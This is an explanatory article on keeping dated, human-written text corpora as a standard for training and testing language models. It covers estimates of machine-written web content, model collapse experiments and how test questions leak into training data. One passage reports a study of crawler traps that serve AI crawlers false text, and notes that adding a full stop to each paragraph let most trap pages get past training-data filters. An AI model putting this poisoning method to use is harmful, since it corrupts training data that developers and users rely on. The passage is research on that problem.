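# Preserving Uncontaminated Reference Corpora for Training and Evaluating AI Models

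## What a reference corpus is and what it should be free of

A reference corpus is a fixed, documented collection of texts kept as a standard for training language models, testing them, or comparing other writing against. Linguists have kept such collections for decades. They have drawn new interest since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and machine-written prose began to spread across the web. Readers can be fairly sure that a person wrote a text from before that date, but less sure about later text. Some researchers, engineers and publishers now argue for setting the earlier text aside while it is still easy to identify.

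### How models learn, and how developers test them

A language model learns mostly through pretraining. Developers have it predict the next token in passages of text and slightly adjust its internal numbers after each batch of predictions. A token is a short string of characters, often a whole common word or a piece of a rarer one. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word.

The training corpus is all the text used in this process. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Zittrain, 2025) reports that 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library contain 242 billion tokens, or about 246,000 per volume. Leading developers now pretrain on trillions of tokens, so even a large library covers only part of what they use.

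Much of the rest comes from web crawls. A crawler is a program that downloads a page, follows its links to other pages and stores what it finds. The non-profit Common Crawl regularly publishes large crawls, and many training corpora are filtered versions of them. A spokesperson for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Fortune (2026) that besides public web data, the company trains on datasets it buys and data it generates internally. The internally generated data is synthetic data, meaning text that a model produces specifically for training.

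After pretraining, developers train the model further on much smaller sets of chosen examples, which shape how it converses. Mahari and Longpre point out in *Discit ergo est* that each of these examples can matter a good deal, whereas leaving particular documents out of pretraining seldom has a visible effect.

Developers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score is informative only if the model had to work out the answers. If its training data included the questions, the model may have memorized the answers.

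### Two faults with one name

People who work on training data use "contamination" to mean two things. Generated-text contamination is machine-written text in a collection meant to be human-written. Test leakage is test questions, their answers or close variants appearing in a model's training data. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* (Burden, Chiodo and colleagues) is about generated-text contamination, and it warns that AI developers usually use the word to mean test leakage.

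Generated text gets into a corpus because people publish what chatbots write and crawlers collect it. Training on this text may cause model collapse, a loss of quality or variety when successive generations of models are trained on the output of earlier ones. Someone compiling a corpus can try to keep generated text out by excluding documents dated after a cutoff, by running software that tries to detect machine-written text, or by requiring provenance, a record of where each document came from and who wrote it.

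Test questions can leak into training data without any involvement from AI. For example, a researcher posts a benchmark online, a student copies some of the questions into a blog post, and the next crawl picks up both. A cutoff date prevents leakage only for tests that appeared after it. The usual remedies are to search the training data for matching passages, write new questions, or keep a held-out test set secret so that no developer can train on it.

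A corpus can therefore be free of one kind of contamination and still contain the other. A web crawl from 2019 contains almost no chatbot prose, but it may well contain benchmarks published in 2016. A developer could also generate a million short stories with a model and screen them against every known benchmark, producing a corpus that is entirely machine-written but free of test questions. Burden and colleagues call the two problems unrelated. This is true of the remedies, but the problems occasionally overlap, as when someone posts a chatbot's answer to a benchmark question on a forum.

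### Three jobs and one Wikipedia dump

A preserved corpus might serve as training material, as a basis for tests, or as a standard for checking other text. These uses have different requirements, though advocates of preservation often don't distinguish between them. The Wikipedia dump of August 2022 is a good example for comparing those requirements. It is a file of the site's articles as they stood on one day, about three months before ChatGPT was released.

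A training corpus needs volume and variety. English Wikipedia held roughly four billion words at the time, or between five and six billion tokens, a little over two per cent of the Harvard books' total. Its prose is careful and covers many subjects, but no developer could build a large model from it alone. Perfect purity matters less for training. Programs have written Wikipedia articles since 2002, when one turned American census tables into tens of thousands of short entries on towns, and developers have continued to train on Wikipedia without evident trouble.

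The same file is a much weaker basis for tests, and its age doesn't help. Wikipedia is free to download and is a standard ingredient of training corpora, so almost any current model has already been trained on these articles. Questions drawn straight from them would largely measure memory. Some established benchmarks were also built from Wikipedia. SQuAD, the Stanford question-answering test published in 2016, consists of questions about Wikipedia passages that contain the answers. A test writer can instead compare the dump with a later one, find the facts that changed in between, and ask about those. A model whose training data ended in August 2022 could not have memorised the new answers.

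A corpus used to check other text has different requirements. Suppose an editor suspects that chatbots have written part of today's Wikipedia. She can compare how often certain words occur in the 2022 articles and in the current ones, and look for jumps. The 2022 file doesn't need to be secret or especially large. A word that occurs once in a million words would appear in it about 4,000 times, which is enough. But the file's date must be right and its text clean, because machine-written prose in the baseline would hide the difference she is looking for. The genre must also match, since an encyclopedia is a poor baseline for love letters or forum posts.

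The cutoff date also depends on what the corpus is for. Burden and colleagues treat data from before 2022 as almost certainly clean, but think data from 2024 might still be clean enough for training. Someone measuring how people write would want a cutoff earlier than 2022, since developers could already buy access to GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, before then.

### Where the idea came from

The idea became popular through a comparison with "low-background" steel, which was made before 1945. From that year onwards, nuclear explosions put radioactive isotopes such as cobalt-60 into the atmosphere, and traces of them got into new steel because steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron. These traces were tiny but could still disturb instruments that count very faint radiation. Builders of particle detectors, and of the chambers that measure radioactivity inside a human body, therefore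 looked for the older steel, some of which came from scrapped or sunken ships.

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, users of the programmers' forum Hacker News were asking whether it had contaminated the web as nuclear explosions had contaminated new steel from 1945 onward. In March 2023 John Graham-Cumming, then chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, registered lowbackgroundsteel.ai and began posting about sources of data from before ChatGPT, according to The Register's *The launch of ChatGPT polluted the world forever*. His list includes the August 2022 Wikipedia dump. The site links to collections that other people hold, so it depends on them to keep those collections.

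The wordfreq project then ended, at least partly for the reason the metaphor suggests. This software library reports how often words occur in more than 40 languages. Its creator, Robyn Speer, drew on eight kinds of source, among them Wikipedia, film subtitles, news, books, web pages, Twitter and Reddit. The library finds a word's frequency in each source, drops the highest and lowest figures, averages the rest, and rescales the list so that it adds up to one. Speer, in *wordfreq*, compares this method to the scoring of Olympic figure skating. English has seven sources, so five figures remain for each word. The method limits the damage from one unusual source, but dropping two figures does not remove machine-written text that enters web pages, Wikipedia and social media all at once.

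In 2024 Speer announced that the data, which runs to about 2021, would get no further updates. The first reason she gave in her note, *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, was that the data had become polluted, and she doubted that anyone had "reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans". As an example, she cited a report by Philip Shapira that ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" had made the word about ten times as common overall.

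If a collection mixes human and machine writing, a word-frequency list made from it can't show how often people use each word. Let $p$ be the machine-written share of the collection and $k$ be how many times as often machines use a word as people do. The word's frequency in the whole collection is then $(1-p)+pk$ times its frequency among people. A tenfold rise in "delve" could mean that machines wrote a tenth of the text and used the word 91 times as often as people, or that they wrote half of it and used the word 19 times as often. It could also mean that people had started using the word more themselves. The overall frequency is the same in each case, so a linguist who has only that figure can't work out how often people use the word.

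Speer's other two reasons had nothing to do with purity. Twitter, by then called X, no longer offered its raw feed, and Reddit had begun to sell archives it once gave away. She also wanted no part in a field that generative AI had taken over, at a time when people had good reason to resent anyone collecting their writing. The headline of 404 Media's *Project Analyzing Human Language Usage Shuts Down* attributes the shutdown to pollution alone. The last version remains available, as Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’* noted, and is as good a record of usage up to 2021 as it ever was, so the 404 Media article goes too far in describing the project as no longer having any utility. Speer's problem was measuring how people write, and it would remain even if training on machine-written text never harmed a model.

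By 2026, ISBNdb, a book-database company, was advertising old printed books to AI developers as a source certain to contain no machine-written text, according to 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books*. Nine days after that report, ISBNdb put a note on its homepage, and 404 Media then reported that the company had withdrawn the offer, denied ever having bought, scanned or sold a book for AI training, and called the pages a "test of market interest". The advertisement suggests what a seller thought developers might want, but it is rather poor evidence of what they buy.

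### Where the steel comparison breaks down

The radioactive contamination of new steel mostly went away. Atmospheric nuclear testing added at most 0.11 millisieverts a year to a natural dose of about 2.4, and the excess began to fall in 1963, when the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty took effect. By 2008 it had fallen to 0.005. New steel is now clean enough for nearly every purpose, and only the most sensitive experiments still use old metal, such as lead from Roman shipwrecks. Swan, in *Lab Babble*, calls 2022 the digital world's 1945 and pre-2022 content precious, but he concedes that modern steelmaking produces uncontaminated metal and that old steel was never very rare. Taken at face value, the steel precedent would suggest waiting for the contamination to fade.

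Waiting does not help with text as it does with steel. Cobalt-60 loses half its radioactivity about every five years, while a machine-written web page stays machine-written. No treaty limits the supply of machine-written text, which is still growing. A physicist can also measure the radioactivity of a piece of steel with a detector, but nobody has an equally dependable instrument for prose. Burden and colleagues judge the present methods of detecting and removing machine-written content "not very effective".

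In other respects, text has the advantage over pre-1945 steel. Glacial Errata, a newsletter, points out that people can always write more text without AI, whereas nobody can make more pre-1945 steel. Text whose human origin a stranger can verify has become scarce, but for old text the date provides most of the evidence. Text is also easy to copy. A ship's plates can shield only one laboratory, but a thousand laboratories can use the same corpus at once (unless they want it for secret tests, where every copy is a risk). However, text goes out of date, while old steel shields as well as new steel does. A model trained only on the August 2022 dump would know nothing about later events.

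### The question and the main positions

Should anyone deliberately preserve collections of human-written text of known date as a standard for training, testing and checking future models? If so, which collections should they preserve, and who should keep them?

Burden and colleagues want an independent data trustee to store surviving pre-2022 data, keep collecting text of verifiable human origin, and grant fair access to it, because companies that enter the market late cannot gather such data themselves. Rajiv Pant's argument to publishers in *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media’s Most Valuable Asset* (2025) depends less on any theory of training. He says that their archives record a period nobody can recreate, and that they should preserve them before they know all the uses. Speer's experience supports a narrower view, that clean old text is needed chiefly for measuring language, whether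 or not it helps models. Sceptics about the training argument reply that synthetic data often does no harm when developers add it to human text instead of replacing that text, and that developers now produce it on purpose. Many test designers prefer new, secret questions to old public documents. Others object to storing human writing centrally, because the store could leak private information or an attacker could quietly corrupt it, a danger that Burden and colleagues acknowledge in their proposal.

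## How much of the web is machine-written

The case for preserving old text depends partly on how much machine-written text a new collection would contain. Estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from 10 per cent of web pages to 50 per cent of new articles. They differ mostly because researchers chose to count different things, and partly because they treated their detectors' mistakes differently.

Web pages have no reliable label showing who wrote them, so researchers estimate the machine-written share from samples. They draw pages at random from an archive such as Common Crawl, strip out menus and footers, and run the remaining text through a detector, a program that estimates whether a language model produced it. Some then correct the share of flagged pages for the detector's error rates, but many do not.

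### Two kinds of detector

Open Pangram is a classifier for detecting machine-written text. The company Pangram built it by fine-tuning a small language model on texts known to be written by people, written by people and edited by a model, or written entirely by a model. It scores each text from 0 (human) to 1 (fully generated), and the user chooses the score at which a text is flagged. It detects partial machine involvement well, but its accuracy on text from models released after it was trained is uncertain.

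Binoculars needs no labelled examples. It uses perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns lower probabilities to a text's successive tokens. Chatbots mostly choose probable words, so their prose tends to have low perplexity. But perplexity also depends on the subject. A plain recipe is predictable whoever writes it, and a chatbot given a bizarre request will produce improbable text. Binoculars allows for this by running two closely related models and dividing the text's perplexity by a "cross-perplexity", which measures how improbable one model's predictions for the text are according to the other. A low ratio means that the text is about as predictable as a model's own choices would be, so Binoculars classifies it as machine-written.

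*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used Binoculars to look for websites that are mostly machine-written. This method can mistake famous texts for machine writing, and it led He and Govindan to flag a site that hosts the Bible, which models have memorised. Newer models are a bigger problem. In 2025 the method caught nearly all the sites that He and Govindan had made with Wix's AI website builder, but after Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026, it caught none of 67 new sites. It also missed every site they made with GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector classified all 1,320 pages in a follow-up test correctly, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

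### Correcting for the errors

A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of human texts it wrongly flags. Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate. If $p$ is the true share of machine-written pages and $q$ the share that the detector flags, then $q$ has two parts, the machine-written pages it catches and the human pages it gets wrong:

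$$q = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Open Pangram has a sensitivity of 72.5 per cent and a false-positive rate of 4.5 per cent in English. If the detector flags 20 per cent of pages, the true share is (20 − 4.5) / (72.5 − 4.5), or about 23 per cent. If it flags 5 per cent, the true share is under 1 per cent and about nine in ten flags are mistakes. At these error rates, the flagged share is too high when it is below about 14 per cent and too low when it is above that.

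The correction depends on accurate estimates of the detector's error rates. To estimate the false positive rate, Visokay and colleagues ran the detector on web pages from before 2022 and treated every flag as an error. They had set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 1 per cent of human text in standard test collections, but it flagged 4.5 per cent of the English web pages. It flagged 28.5 per cent of pages that mixed English with another language, apparently because site templates triggered it.

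Sensitivity is harder to estimate because nobody has a large sample of web pages known to be machine-written. The figure of 0.725 comes from test collections, after the researchers removed texts that resembled the detector's training data. With those texts included, it would have been 0.899. Much of the machine text in those collections came from models from 2023.

### The largest count

Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They included pages in every language, but only those with at least 500 characters of main text, which make up 58 per cent of what Common Crawl captured. They fitted a statistical model that estimates prevalence and the detectors' error rates together, separately for pages of different languages, lengths and kinds of site, rather than applying the formula once. They estimate that by August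 2026 about 24 per cent of pages contained text that a language model had generated or edited. This figure includes pages that a person wrote and a chatbot polished.

The share rose by 0.2 percentage points a year before February 2023, by 4.6 points a year from then until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The researchers also sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is high when many well-linked sites link to a site. Machine text appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages in the most central tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. It appeared on 27.5 per cent of pages in the least central tier, which includes the sites of dog walkers, roofing contractors and pizza restaurants. The two outermost tiers hold about 70 per cent of the pages and account for 79 per cent of the growth since December 2021. Differences in language,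 page length and domain ending explain almost none of the variation between tiers.

The estimated share of machine-written pages varies even more by domain ending than by centrality. It is 29.5 per cent for .com pages, 14.6 per cent for .org, and about 6 per cent for both .edu and .gov. It is 32.8 per cent for English-only pages and 17.0 per cent for pages with no English. The last figure is uncertain because Open Pangram catches only about 36 per cent of machine text in other languages, and other reasonable versions of the model give estimates from 13 to 18 per cent.

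The headline estimate's stated margin of 22.9 to 24.4 per cent is too narrow because it assumes that the detectors' error rates shifted only once, after 2021. Fifteen variants of the model that kept this assumption gave between 22.3 and 24.2 per cent, but a small pilot that let the false-positive rate drift freely gave anything from 9 to 22 per cent. A rise in flags can mean more machine text or a worse detector, and the flags alone aren't enough to tell which. The fitted model puts the second detector, Binoculars, close to chance on pre-2022 web pages, and in the latest crawls it flagged only 8 to 13 per cent of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, so in practice the estimate depends on Open Pangram alone.

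Machine-written text is spread unevenly across the web, which helps anyone collecting new text, because government and university sites still contain fairly little of it. A site's age is a poor guide to whether its text is machine-written. Of the mostly machine-written sites that He and Govindan found in Bing's search results, two thirds had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023. CGS.org once belonged to the non-profit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos. The machine-written share also varies widely between publishers. Earlier studies reviewed in *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) put it at just over 5 per cent of new English Wikipedia articles and around 40 per cent of articles on Medium and Quora.

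### Why other counts differ

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center ran Open Pangram on 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). In their July 2026 sample, 10 per cent of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among the pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35 per cent.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, grouped English pages from the Internet Archive by the month the archive first captured them. A commercial version of the AI-text detector Pangram classified about 35 per cent of each month's new pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, Graphite, an agency that helps companies attract web traffic, averaged the results of three commercial detectors on 55,400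 dated English articles and found that about half of those published in early 2026 were mostly machine-written.

| Count | What it covers | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with enough text, all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT, July 2026 | 35% |
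| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles with a date, early 2026 | 50% |

Estimates of how much of the web is machine-written differ mainly by whether they cover all pages or only recent ones. A crawl from 2026 still contains many pages written in 2012. Excluding older pages from Pew's sample raises the machine-written share from 10 to 35 per cent.

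The 35 per cent figure needs some care, however, because only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date, and they are not a random subset, according to the methodology page of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*. Graphite's sample is even more selective, containing only articles and list-style posts with both a date and a type of markup that publishers add largely for search engines. Companies that want search traffic have the most obvious reason to generate articles in bulk, so half is probably too high for new web text in general.

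Pew finds that 10 per cent of English pages are machine-written, while Visokay and colleagues find 33 per cent. Both studies use the same detector and cover new and old pages, so recency cannot explain the difference. Part of it arises because Pew counted pages with very little text and ran the detector on whole pages, including menus. Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag 13 to 19 per cent under those conditions. They describe this range as bracketing Pew's figure, but 10 lies below it. The threshold probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. Pew chose its threshold to match Pangram's commercial product and flagged only about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, while Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5 per cent. Pew also did not correct for detector errors, but this matters less. Assuming a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and the same sensitivity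 of 0.725, a correction would raise its figure from 10 to about 13 per cent.

Studies also differ on the trend. Graphite finds that the machine-written share of new articles levelled off at about half in early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues find that growth across the whole web sped up at that time. Both could be right. If machines write half of all new articles every year, their share of the accumulated total keeps climbing towards half. The share may also have levelled off for articles but not for other kinds of page, since much of the growth is on small businesses' sites. Graphite attributes the levelling off to publishers noticing that machine-written articles did badly in search. Data from He and Govindan give little support for this explanation on Bing, where mostly machine-written sites had a median rank of 12 and other sites 11.

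A third possibility is that detectors miss more text from newer models. He and Govindan found that 25 per cent of sites first archived in early 2025 were mostly machine-written, but only about 21 per cent of those from early 2026. They suspect that their detector is missing more machine-written text, and the Wix test makes that seem likely. This objection applies less to Graphite's plateau, because Graphite tested its detectors on articles from GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and they missed under 2 per cent on average. However, the models wrote those articles from a short summary, and no human rewrote them.

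The best available estimate is that a quarter of the substantial pages in a whole crawl are machine-written. A developer who collects only new English text can expect a third or more to be machine-written. All of the counts are far below the forecast in a 2022 Europol report, quoted in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), that AI would generate 90 per cent of online content by 2026.

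### What has changed in the text

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about how machine-written text is affecting the web. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they calculated the machine-written share of their sample and a measure of the property each belief concerned, then checked whether the two rose and fell together.

Two of the six tests gave a significant result. As the machine-written share rose, pages became more similar in meaning (a correlation of 0.47) and more positive in tone (0.56). The measure of meaning uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts on similar subjects. In a direct comparison, machine-written pages were also 33 per cent more similar to one another than human-written pages were, and their average score for positive sentiment was about double.

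The other four tests found nothing significant. Fifty people fact-checked claims taken from the pages, and the rate of false claims did not rise with the machine share. Writing style, measured by comparing the three-letter sequences in each text, did not become significantly more uniform. Pages did not have fewer outbound links or become more padded and repetitive. In an accompanying survey, however, 75 per cent of American adults thought they were encountering more false information, and 83 per cent thought individual styles were disappearing.

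The two positive results would remain significant after a standard adjustment for running six tests. The nonsignificant results are weaker evidence than they may look. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant, and the correlation for style was 0.24. The test could easily have missed a modest loss of stylistic variety, particularly with so crude a measure. The fact-checking result is somewhat more reassuring because the correlation was slightly negative, but 50 people can check only a tiny sample of the web.

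Pew's word counts suggest that stylistic signs of machine writing can become outdated quickly. Bestvater and colleagues tracked words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", on pages published after ChatGPT's release. The words' combined frequency roughly doubled between early 2023 and early 2024 and has barely changed since, even though the share of pages that the detector flags has kept rising. Em dash use stayed flat until 2025 and then almost doubled. An editor comparing current text with an old corpus therefore can't rely on a fixed list of words.

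### How clean the web was before 2022

These studies treat the web before 2022 as almost entirely human. Visokay and colleagues tested that assumption by running Pangram 4, a commercial detector, on 20,100 pages from 2019 to 2021. It flagged two. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of the same pages, and Pangram 4 agreed with none of those flags. This is good evidence that text resembling a modern chatbot's was very rare. (The statistical model still assigns machine text to about 2 per cent of pages in December 2021, which is more likely leftover error than a real finding.)

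Pangram 4's results are weaker evidence about older kinds of machine text. Dolezal and colleagues found that an earlier commercial version, Pangram v3, did not recognise the output of two older OpenAI models that continue a passage instead of answering a request. If Pangram 4 also misses this kind of text, it would detect none in 2020 even if some existed.

Programs were generating web pages long before language models could write well. He and Govindan note that much of the web in less widely used languages is machine-translated. A program called Lsjbot wrote most of the Cebuano edition of Wikipedia by inserting database entries into sentence templates. Spammers generated pages to manipulate search rankings, and automated accounts posted on social media. According to *Machines in the Crowd?*, researchers usually identified these accounts by their coordinated behaviour, and methods based on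 writing style had limited accuracy. None of the prevalence studies estimates the total amount of this older material.

An English crawl from 2021 contains almost no chatbot prose, but it does contain other machine-written text. This probably matters little for English, because template text and spam are often repetitive enough for ordinary filters to remove. It matters much more for a language with few online writers, where a linguist who treats an old crawl as a record of human usage may be studying the output of translation software.

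### What reaches the training data

Developers filter web crawls before training on them. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, describes using simple rules to remove 76 per cent of the model's Common Crawl pool. The rules discard pages that are very short or very long, repeat themselves heavily, or contain too few letters and digits. Filtering could raise or lower the machine-written share, depending on whether machine-written or human pages survive more often. If a quarter of the pages going in are machine-written, they make up 40 per cent of the result if they are twice as likely as human pages to survive, and 14 per cent if they are half as likely.

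Nobody seems to have measured this share directly, but several findings suggest that filters do little to keep generated text out. Counting only pages that had passed the quality filter of Dolma, a public training corpus, He and Govindan still found that about a fifth of the newest sites were mostly machine-written. Rules that discard short pages may even raise the share of machine text, since Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30 per cent of pages with 300 words or more contain it, against 15 per cent of those with fewer than 150.

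Many developers add a second filter, a classifier that scores each page by its resemblance to examples of good text. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains that the examples for the widely used DCLM filter come from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, and from popular explanations on Reddit. Such a filter could well score a chatbot's tidy explanation above a person's untidy one. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that classifiers of educational value have a similar weakness, since rewriting a text in Wikipedia's style can raise its score enough to get it into the training data.

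Some people generate text to interfere with AI crawlers. A crawler trap, for example, serves them an endless maze of generated pages. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, looked up three addresses that Reddit users had disclosed, for crawler traps and a service that feeds crawlers deliberately false text, and found 564 distinct documents from them in Common Crawl. One page from a trap called Nepenthes had also reached FineWeb, a public training dataset. These amounts are tiny compared with the billions of ordinary pages. But when the researchers ran trap pages through publicly documented filters, only 16.4 per cent passed at first. After they added a full stop to the end of each paragraph, 91.9 per cent passed.

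## How training on model output degrades a model

New web crawls contain a good deal of machine-written text. How much this text harms a model trained on it depends largely on whether the older human text stays in the training data. The most alarming results come from experiments that trained each model only on the previous model's output.

### How rare cases disappear

Suppose that 1 per cent of the sentences in a collection contain a certain dialect word, and that a simple model learns the word's frequency by counting it in a sample of 20 sentences. Each sentence lacks the word with probability 0.99, so all 20 lack it with probability $0.99^{20}$, or about 82 per cent. In that case, the model gives the word a probability of zero and never produces it. A second model trained only on the first one's output will also give the word a probability of zero.

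In the other 18 per cent of cases, the word appears at least once in 20 sentences, and the model overestimates its frequency, at about 5.5 per cent on average. Over many attempts the errors cancel and the average frequency stays at 1 per cent. But although later rounds can correct an overestimate, they can't restore a word whose frequency has fallen to zero. After enough rounds, only one item remains in the collection. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, show that an item's chance of being the survivor equals its original frequency, so this word has a 99 per cent chance of vanishing eventually. Biologists call this process genetic drift.

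Larger samples slow the degradation, and common content is safe for a very long time. A word that appears in one sentence in 100 is missing from only about two in a billion samples of 2,000 sentences. However, a fact that appears in one document in a million is missing from 37 per cent of samples of a million documents. Human writing is full of facts this rare, and some can be lost in the first round of training.

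Quantities that vary continuously, such as sentence length, lose their extremes in a similar way. Suppose that the lengths follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which has a mean and a variance. Each model estimates both from $n$ values that its predecessor generated, and then generates $n$ values for its successor. If it uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable, its variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean sits closer to the sampled values than the true mean does, so the estimated variance is too small. On average it is $(n-1)/n$ of the true figure, a textbook result that also follows from the formulas of Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. After $t$ rounds the expected variance is

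$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t \sigma_0^2$$

With 100 values per round, 37 per cent of the variance remains after 100 rounds and less than 1 per cent after 500.

Statisticians normally correct the variance estimate by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance still shrinks in almost every individual run. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, and the product of many such factors tends to fall. For example, a fall of 50 per cent followed by a rise of 50 per cent leaves 75 per cent of the starting value. A few runs with enormous variances keep the average up. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero with probability one even with the corrected estimate.

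These examples contain only sampling error, which would disappear if the samples were infinitely large. Shumailov and colleagues describe two other kinds of error that would remain. A model may be too simple to represent the data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. The training procedure may also favour some solutions over others, regardless of the data. Either kind of error can enter the next generation's data and grow.

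### The founding experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity on held-out articles fell from 115 to 34, which is roughly like choosing among 34 equally likely tokens instead of 115. They then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block with 64 more. They trained the next model on these continuations, which formed an artificial dataset of the same size. They continued to a ninth generation and ran the experiment five times.

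When the researchers kept none of the original articles, later models' perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. This is a serious decline, though the models still did far better than OPT-125m had before any fine-tuning. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, the decline was minor. This suggests that keeping a small share of the originals prevents most of the decline, but the comparison is imperfect because these models also trained for ten passes over the data, while the others trained for only five.

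More of the generated text consisted of passages to which the first model would have assigned high probability, which fits the account of disappearing rare cases. But some passages were so strange that the first model would never have produced them. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. To check whether repetition was causing the decline, the researchers added a penalty for repetition, and perplexity doubled.

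Part of the narrowing probably came from how Shumailov and colleagues generated the text. They used beam search, which keeps only the few most probable continuations at each step, so unusual phrasing would have become rarer even if every model had learned its data perfectly. The experiment was also limited to fine-tuning a small model. Shumailov and colleagues say they could easily show collapse in larger models trained from scratch, but chose not to because of the energy it would take. They conclude that developers need continued access to the original data and to new text not generated by models.

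### Replacement and accumulation

Old web pages generally remain online after a developer releases a new model, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of training successive generations of models. Under replacement, each generation trains only on the output of the one before it. Under accumulation, each generation trains on the original data plus the output of all earlier generations.

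They worked out the consequences for linear regression, where a model predicts a number $y$ from $d$ input variables. The first model learns from $T$ real observations. It then generates a new $y$ for each of the same inputs, with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the next model learns from those. An earlier paper by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had shown that under replacement the expected error of the $n$th model is

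$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

Every generation adds the same amount of error, so the tenth model has ten times the error of the first. Under accumulation, Gerstgrasser and colleagues find

$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The $i$th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the model $1/i$ as much as the first batch's did. Its contribution to the squared error is therefore $1/i^2$ as large, and the sum of these terms never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. The tenth model has 1.55 times the first model's squared error, and the hundredth has 1.63 times.

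Accumulation also gives later models more data, which slows the decline, but stopping it requires the retained data. If a developer discards the originals and generates a larger dataset each time to match the accumulated amount, the error still grows without limit, though only logarithmically. It reaches 2.9 times the first model's error at the tenth generation and 5.2 times at the hundredth.

The result assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the model has the right form, and that its errors are random rather than consistently in one direction. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the bound beyond the original regression problem.

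Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. Each generation produced a new dataset of the same size. They measured cross-entropy loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better.

| Model | First generation | Fourth, replacement | Fourth, accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
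| The same, sampling at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

By the tenth generation of replacement, the GPT-2 model's loss had reached 2.91, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 6 to 18. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours likely tokens. Collapse under replacement was far worse at a temperature of 0.3, where the model rarely picks an unlikely token, than in the other runs, which used a temperature of 1 and left the model's probabilities unchanged. This supports the suspicion that beam search contributed to the decline in the OPT-125m experiment.

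The slight improvement under accumulation doesn't show that the generated stories were useful, since the fourth model trained on four times as much data as the first. Other runs from the same paper suggest that they weren't very useful. With only a fifth of the stories, one pass over the originals gave a loss of 2.56. Adding three generations of synthetic stories lowered the loss to 2.28, while going over the same originals three times lowered it to 1.99 with less computation.

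GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in these experiments was itself model output. The runs show the value of keeping the first generation of data, but they provide no evidence that it matters whether a person wrote that data.

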